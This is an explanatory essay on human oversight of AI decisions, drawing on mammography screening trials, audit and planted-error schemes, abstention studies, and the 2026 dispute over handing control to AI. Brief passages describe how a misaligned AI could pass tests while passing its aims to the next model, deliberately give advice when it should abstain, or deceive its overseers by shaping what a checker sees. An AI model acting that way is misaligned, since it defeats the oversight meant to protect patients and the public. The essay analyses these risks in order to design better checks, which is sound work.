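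In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that many laws ignore this problem. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what any of these policies call for. Organizations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

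Green also objects that these policies make flawed algorithms look safe. A government can praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. For example, police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators should have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system.

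Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

The Allegheny County study is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Green, who cites it as an exception. Most of Green's other evidence is about people judging one recommendation at a time, so it counts mainly against relying on people to catch ordinary errors. It doesn't rule out using independent readings to expose a large breakdown. But Green's demand for evidence applies to that purpose too. A hospital that relies on disagreements to detect a breakdown should be able to show that its radiologists read the scans independently and that someone counts the disagreements.

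Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on those outputs too much, and disregard, override or reverse them. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for AI in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

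Article 14 requires more than a human signature, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at every decision. Gaube and colleagues would divide the work among people who correct individual outputs as they appear, developers who watch for trends across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. If disagreements doubled over a month, someone with the monthly figures would be much more likely to notice than a radiologist working through a pile of scans.

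### When a person should step aside

If people are poor monitors of a reliable system, it may be better not to give them that job. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough to make people complacent but still makes errors that matter. Nobody supervises each gear change of an automatic transmission, because it almost never fails. A growing number of experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have reluctantly concluded that organizations should generally not use a decision tool in high-stakes work until it is much better than a person. At that point, a complacent supervisor does little harm. Until then, an organization could automate only the parts of a job that a machine does almost perfectly, and have people do the rest themselves instead of monitoring the machine.

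The AI in the invented table outperforms the person but still makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Whether the person can safely step aside therefore depends on the consequences of those errors as well as on which of the two is more accurate.

Designers can sometimes limit the harm from an algorithm's errors. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public insurer, received about 2 million injury claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned a system that could approve simple claims by itself but could not decline any. Staff would handle the rest, so the system's mistakes could cost the insurer some money but could not deny an injured person a payment.

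This removes the need for a person to check every approval, but someone still has to notice if the system suddenly starts approving nearly everything, and someone has to be accountable for its rules.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should give AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). These employees extend the argument for deference, saying that once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They compare refusing to continuing to drive after self-driving cars have proved safer.

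Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei expects people to want to "stay in charge" of many decisions, including some that an AI would make better.

Executives at other companies objected to a handover but did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic responded that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

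Amodei replied the day the report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...", and distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were automating the same kinds of work. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks.

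The two sides seem to disagree less than it sounds. All of these executives say that people should stay in control of society, and all of their companies sell systems that do more and more work alone. But some tasks are also ways of governing. An AI that decided who gets bail would be exercising the power of the state. If it made fewer mistakes than judges, that would be a strong reason to use its predictions, but defendants would still need someone with the authority to hear their objections and change the decision.

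Building new AI systems is also hard to treat as routine. Amodei said companies may need to slow or stop automating this work if people can't supervise it adequately. According to The Straits Times, Claude already wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Tests can show whether that code works, but a misaligned AI could write code that passes them and still transfer its aims to the next model.

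## Whether following the AI and checking it conflict

A hospital may want its radiologists to follow an accurate AI and also to catch the AI's failures. The argument that these aims conflict has three premises:

1. Deference makes the final answer follow the AI's.
2. A safety check needs a human judgment that can depart from the AI's.
3. One person gives one answer per case.

If all three are true, people can check the AI more only by following it less. In the invented table of 1,000 cases, a person who always defers to the AI gets 900 right answers but corrects none of the 60 errors they could have corrected. Someone who overrides the AI at the same rates as the dermatology physicians corrects about 39 of those errors but also rejects right advice in 57 cases, and so gets 882 right answers.

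The first two premises are true almost by definition. The third describes a common way of working, which an organization can change. Suppose the radiologist writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, and the hospital always uses the AI's answer. The hospital still gets 900 right answers, and it can detect a breakdown by counting how often the two disagree. But nobody corrects individual errors, and the hospital pays for 1,000 readings that change no patient's result. Other arrangements allow some corrections or save some of the radiologist's time.

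### Reading first and comparing afterward

Independent readings can also help decide individual cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie, so the result is the same as a majority vote of three.

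The researchers simulated these votes using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. On average, the votes were 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. The votes were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

The two methods handled disagreements very differently:

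| Who settles the disagreement | Right when only the AI was right at first | Right when only the first person was right |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who had already answered rarely switched to the AI's answer, even when it was right. A second person, with no earlier answer to defend, independently reached the AI's right answer about twice as often. When the AI was wrong, the votes were 11.9 points less accurate than people who had the AI's advice. But the votes were more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

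These rates, applied to the invented table, give 842 right answers for a person with advice, 882 for the vote and 900 for the AI alone. The vote corrects 28 of the 60 errors that the first person could have corrected, while the person with advice corrects 48. If only the final answers count, the vote follows the AI more and checks it less than the person with advice does. But unlike ordinary advice, the vote keeps the first person's judgment independent, so a sudden rise in disagreements would still be visible.

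If people and AI made errors independently, the vote would do better, giving 928 right answers as in the earlier example of an AI and two doctors. But some cases are hard for both people and AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the actual second readers agreed with the AI more than half the time.

The vote also needs a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best people for this role. For the least accurate third of participants, a vote with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third beat AI advice by 17 points.

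The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested independent readings on real patients. Many European breast screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, and suspicious scans go to a group discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results, and that a high enough AI score sent a scan to the discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found about 2% fewer. Chance could explain both differences, but they suggest that a radiologist who reads independently adds something to the AI, and that replacing the second radiologist needn't lower detection.

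### Letting the AI handle some scans with less human reading

Selective automation saves more time by letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people. The chest X-ray and fact-checking experiments both pointed to this arrangement. Suppose the AI in the invented table is right in 760 of the 800 cases where it is most confident and in 140 of the other 200. If people decide those 200 instead and get 150 right, the total is 910 right answers with a fifth of the human work. People don't have to decide whether to follow the AI, because each case is decided by one or the other. But nobody checks the AI's 800 cases, so its 40 errors there go uncorrected, as would many more if it broke down.

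Studies of breast screening have tested how far human reading can safely be reduced. The MASAI trial in Sweden was the first randomized trial of AI in a mammography screening program. It assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

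In the trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44.2% less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening misses them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

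In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

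A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI but could see the AI's marks, so the trial doesn't show whether a single reader would notice if the AI failed. It also used an older version of the software. On Norwegian scans, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% for the version in MASAI. That would send more cancers to two readers. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share was about 45% with both versions.

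A Spanish trial called AITIC let the AI clear low-risk scans without human reading. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this approach with standard reading among 31,301 women. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the AI approach cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, and the trial could not show that its recall rate was acceptably close to the standard one. With three-dimensional mammograms, detection and recalls stayed about the same, so the effect may depend on the type of scan.

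Another design would send only high-risk scans to a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses an analysis of 30,724 past Norwegian examinations in which this design would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Researchers using past scans can count the cancers that the AI would have missed, but they can't fully count any extra ones it would have found, because nobody followed up the women whose scans only the AI flagged as suspicious.

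### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study combined following and checking in a different way. The AI gave no warning about a suspicious scan until the radiologist had made a decision, so the warning could prompt a second look without influencing the first. If the radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

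Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each scan, and for 260,739 women at least one of them used the AI. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar.

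PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for scans that it had tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable scans. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. Several other statistical methods gave similar results.

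The alert appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, including the scans of 204 women who had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many of the rejected alerts were also right, because women whose radiologist rejected an alert usually had no further tests. The answer depends on which of them later develop cancer.

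The AI also tagged 59% of the scans in the AI group as normal, and the radiologists could see this tag before they read the scan. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for these scans and 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Reading easy scans quickly may be sensible, but these readings were not independent of the AI. The order in which information appeared was therefore better for catching the radiologists' mistakes than for catching the AI's.

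Even so, radiologists sent 8,032 of the "normal" scans to a group discussion. The groups recalled 1,905 of those women, and 20 had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole. Reading the 154,891 scans tagged as normal also took about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found, if both radiologists spent the average of 39 seconds on each scan.

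Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those scans. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher. This is a good case for automation if human reading serves only to catch ordinary errors. But the calculation assumes that the AI keeps working as it did during the study. If a faulty update made it tag every scan as normal, a screening program where nobody read those scans would find no cancers until someone noticed the fault.

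CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the EDITH trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Zhang (2026), a reporter for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that at least one radiologist will still read every scan. If the trial succeeds, some scans may later need one radiologist instead of two.

### Pausing without replacing the answer

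Another arrangement lets a person stop or escalate a case but not replace the AI's answer, much as a nurse holds a doubtful drug dose until a pharmacist checks it. This suits people who can spot something odd but don't know the right answer.

The group discussions in PRAIM are the closest example from practice. A radiologist who disagreed with a "normal" tag couldn't decide alone to recall the woman, and had to refer the case to a group of at least three radiologists, including a senior one. The groups declined to recall about three-quarters of these women. If every disagreement had led directly to a recall, 8,032 women would have been called back instead of 1,905. But PRAIM didn't compare this rule with one that let a single radiologist decide, so it can't show how many cancers the groups wrongly dismissed.

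Escalation also postpones part of the conflict, because someone still has to settle the case. If that person is less accurate than the AI, the final answer may be worse than if nobody had objected. The second look should therefore add new information, such as another scan, a laboratory test or a call to the patient. Another opinion about the same image carries the same risk as any other override.

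### Planted errors and audits

An organization can also let the AI's answers stand and separately have experts audit a random sample of cases, including ones the AI decided alone. The main gap in selective automation is that no one reviews those cases, and an audit covers some of them without requiring anyone to read everything.

How well audits work depends on what they need to find. If the AI's error rate jumped from 5% to 40%, a sample of 40 cases would contain about 16 errors instead of 2. A rise from 1% to 2% is much harder to detect. In 1,000 audited cases, the expected number of errors would go from 10 to 20. An auditor who raised the alarm at 15 or more errors would catch the change about 90% of the time, but would also raise the alarm about 8% of the time when nothing had changed. Detecting errors that affect only one rare type of patient would require a separate sample of those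 patients.

Audits also need an answer more reliable than the AI's. A tired expert who looks at the same scan for a few seconds doesn't provide one. Several experts reading independently or a later diagnosis might, but both take time. An audit that depends on later diagnoses can reveal a breakdown only after patients have been harmed.

Planted errors test the reviewers instead, and the organization can remove them before they reach anyone because it knows which errors it planted. They also change how reviewers should respond to a suspicion. In the earlier example of an AI that errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer approved an output with an odd detail because it was only 17% likely to be wrong. If the organization replaces 5% of the outputs with natural-looking errors, that likelihood rises to 56% and the same reviewer will reject the output.

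This makes the reviewer more likely to catch real errors, but also more likely to reject correct outputs. Once the organization removes the planted errors, an output with the odd detail is only 17% likely to be wrong, so about five in six of these rejections would be false alarms. Planted errors work best if a rejection leads to a second look, since replacing the AI's answer every time would undo much of the benefit of following it.

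### An AI that abstains when unsure

The AI can withhold its answer when its confidence is low, so that an outside rule doesn't have to choose the cases for people. People could then follow the AI when it answers and use their own judgment when it doesn't. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how withholding answers affects people's willingness to accept advice.

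In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when that seemed beneficial, and it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups then received advice on the last two.

| Participants | Accepted the advice when the AI always gave it | Accepted the advice when the AI sometimes abstained |
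|---|---|---|
| Rated their own expertise highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The abstentions affected self-described experts and other participants differently, and the difference was statistically significant. The small fall among the others could be due to chance. The self-described experts may have found it tiring to compare every recommendation with their own view. If so, an AI that makes fewer recommendations could reduce underreliance among the people most prone to it.

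The experiment doesn't show whether abstention makes people safer, because the AI's advice was always right and it abstained at random rather than when its confidence was low. In practice, abstention helps only if the AI detects when its advice is likely to be wrong. Abstention could also make a confident mistake more dangerous, because people who have learned that the AI gives advice only when its confidence is high have more reason to believe it. An AI may give advice when it should abstain, either because it is broken or because it is misaligned and does so deliberately.

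### Finding the cases that need a person

Selective automation and abstention depend on identifying the cases where a person would do better than the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how well an AI's confidence indicates which cases these are. They gave questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people without special expertise. Some questions required knowledge or careful reading, and others required detecting deception, including sabotage by an AI.

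On the main set of test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so sending only those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best rule based on confidence reached only 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance. The AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

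The researchers then tried to help people with the questions where the AI was least confident by showing them its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. The 5.3-point gain on questions the AI had answered wrongly was not statistically significant.

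Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. People tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was right. But on average the help didn't make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, which are the ones where a check is needed. It mostly failed to make them more accurate. With only 122 test questions, this part of the study could have missed a real gain of a few points.

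Experts might do better than these participants, and GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model may judge its own uncertainty better, but it will also make fewer errors for people to correct. In one set of deception tasks, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. A rule based on the type of case, as with the blurred scans in the earlier example, might therefore send people more of the questions they answer better than the AI than a rule based on the AI's confidence would.

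### Keeping the skill that a check needs

Doctors who follow an AI for years may lose some of their ability to judge cases without it. Following the AI now would then make them worse at checking it later, even if following and checking don't conflict on any single case.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, colonoscopy and breast screening are the fields with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun to use an AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced the AI and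 in 22.4% afterward.

The estimated fall is 6 percentage points, but the true fall could be from about 2 to 10, and the study can't prove that AI caused it. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Workloads may also have changed. The study covered only about three months on each side of the change, which is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the AI's prompts. A loss of attention might be easier to reverse, but it would matter just as much if the AI failed.

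Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. Berger and colleagues cite studies of education in which students relied too heavily on AI and learned less, and others in which people benefited from using AI intermittently or after trying to solve the problem themselves. None of these studies tested whether experienced professionals keep a skill for years while using AI. MASAI and PRAIM can't settle the question either, because the women in both had their scans between 2021 and early 2023, when the radiologists were still new to the AI.

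Even a moderate loss of skill would weaken a check based on disagreements. In the earlier example, a 30-point fall in the AI's accuracy raised the disagreement rate by 18 points. If the person's accuracy had slipped from 80% to 70%, the rate would have risen by only 12 points, and the hospital would have needed more than twice as many cases to be equally sure that something was wrong.

Independent readings could help preserve the skill, since people would have to keep working through cases alone. But they take the time that automation was meant to save. This matters in breast screening, where radiologists are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the EDITH trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

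One compromise is for radiologists to read only a sample of scans without the AI. In the earlier example, 100 readings were enough to detect a large breakdown almost every time. A hospital that handles 1,000 scans a week could have radiologists read a random tenth of them on their own and let the AI decide the rest. These readings would both audit the AI and give the radiologists practice. But they would do little to catch rare errors in the other 900 scans, and it isn't clear whether reading a tenth as many scans would be enough to maintain a radiologist's skill. Trainees would probably need to read more, since they have no earlier skill to preserve.

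### When people can't judge the task at all

Independent readings don't help when people do no better than chance. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews that Berger and colleagues used, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If all errors were independent, a majority vote of two people and the AI would be right only about 70% of the time. Counting how often people disagree with the AI would hardly reveal a breakdown in the AI either, because these people were almost guessing and would disagree with it about half the time whether or not it was right.

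People can still check an AI's answer if a separate procedure can verify it. A biopsy can confirm or rule out a cancer that no radiologist could see on the scan. Mathematics has an even stronger procedure in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The result, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean.

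When an AI writes a proof that Lean can check, following the AI and checking it don't conflict. A mathematician can accept the result without finding the argument intuitive, and Lean would reject an invalid step no matter how good the AI's record was. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Checking the statement is usually much easier than following the whole proof.

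Few decisions can be checked so completely. Nobody can write a formal statement of whether a defendant should get bail, and a biopsy is too invasive to use on every patient. Tests check computer code only partly, since a program with a hidden function can pass them.

Another possibility is to divide a question into parts that people can judge. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into smaller ones and send people the parts where it was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by about 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and did not improve it on the deception tasks. When asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, which people answered without considering the deception. A check can fail this way whenever the system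 being checked decides what the checker sees.

An organization could have another AI do the checking, and it might be able to judge work that people can't. But Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share the blind spots of the systems they monitor and may be deceived. Someone would need to test the checker on planted failures that people already understand, and passing those tests wouldn't guarantee that it would catch failures nobody has thought of.

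If no independent test exists, a person's approval is no evidence that the AI's answer is right. People can still limit how much depends on the answer. They can have the AI act on a small scale first, allow only reversible actions, or refuse to use it where a single failure would be catastrophic. These limits don't require anyone to be more accurate than the AI, but they reduce what a more accurate AI could achieve.
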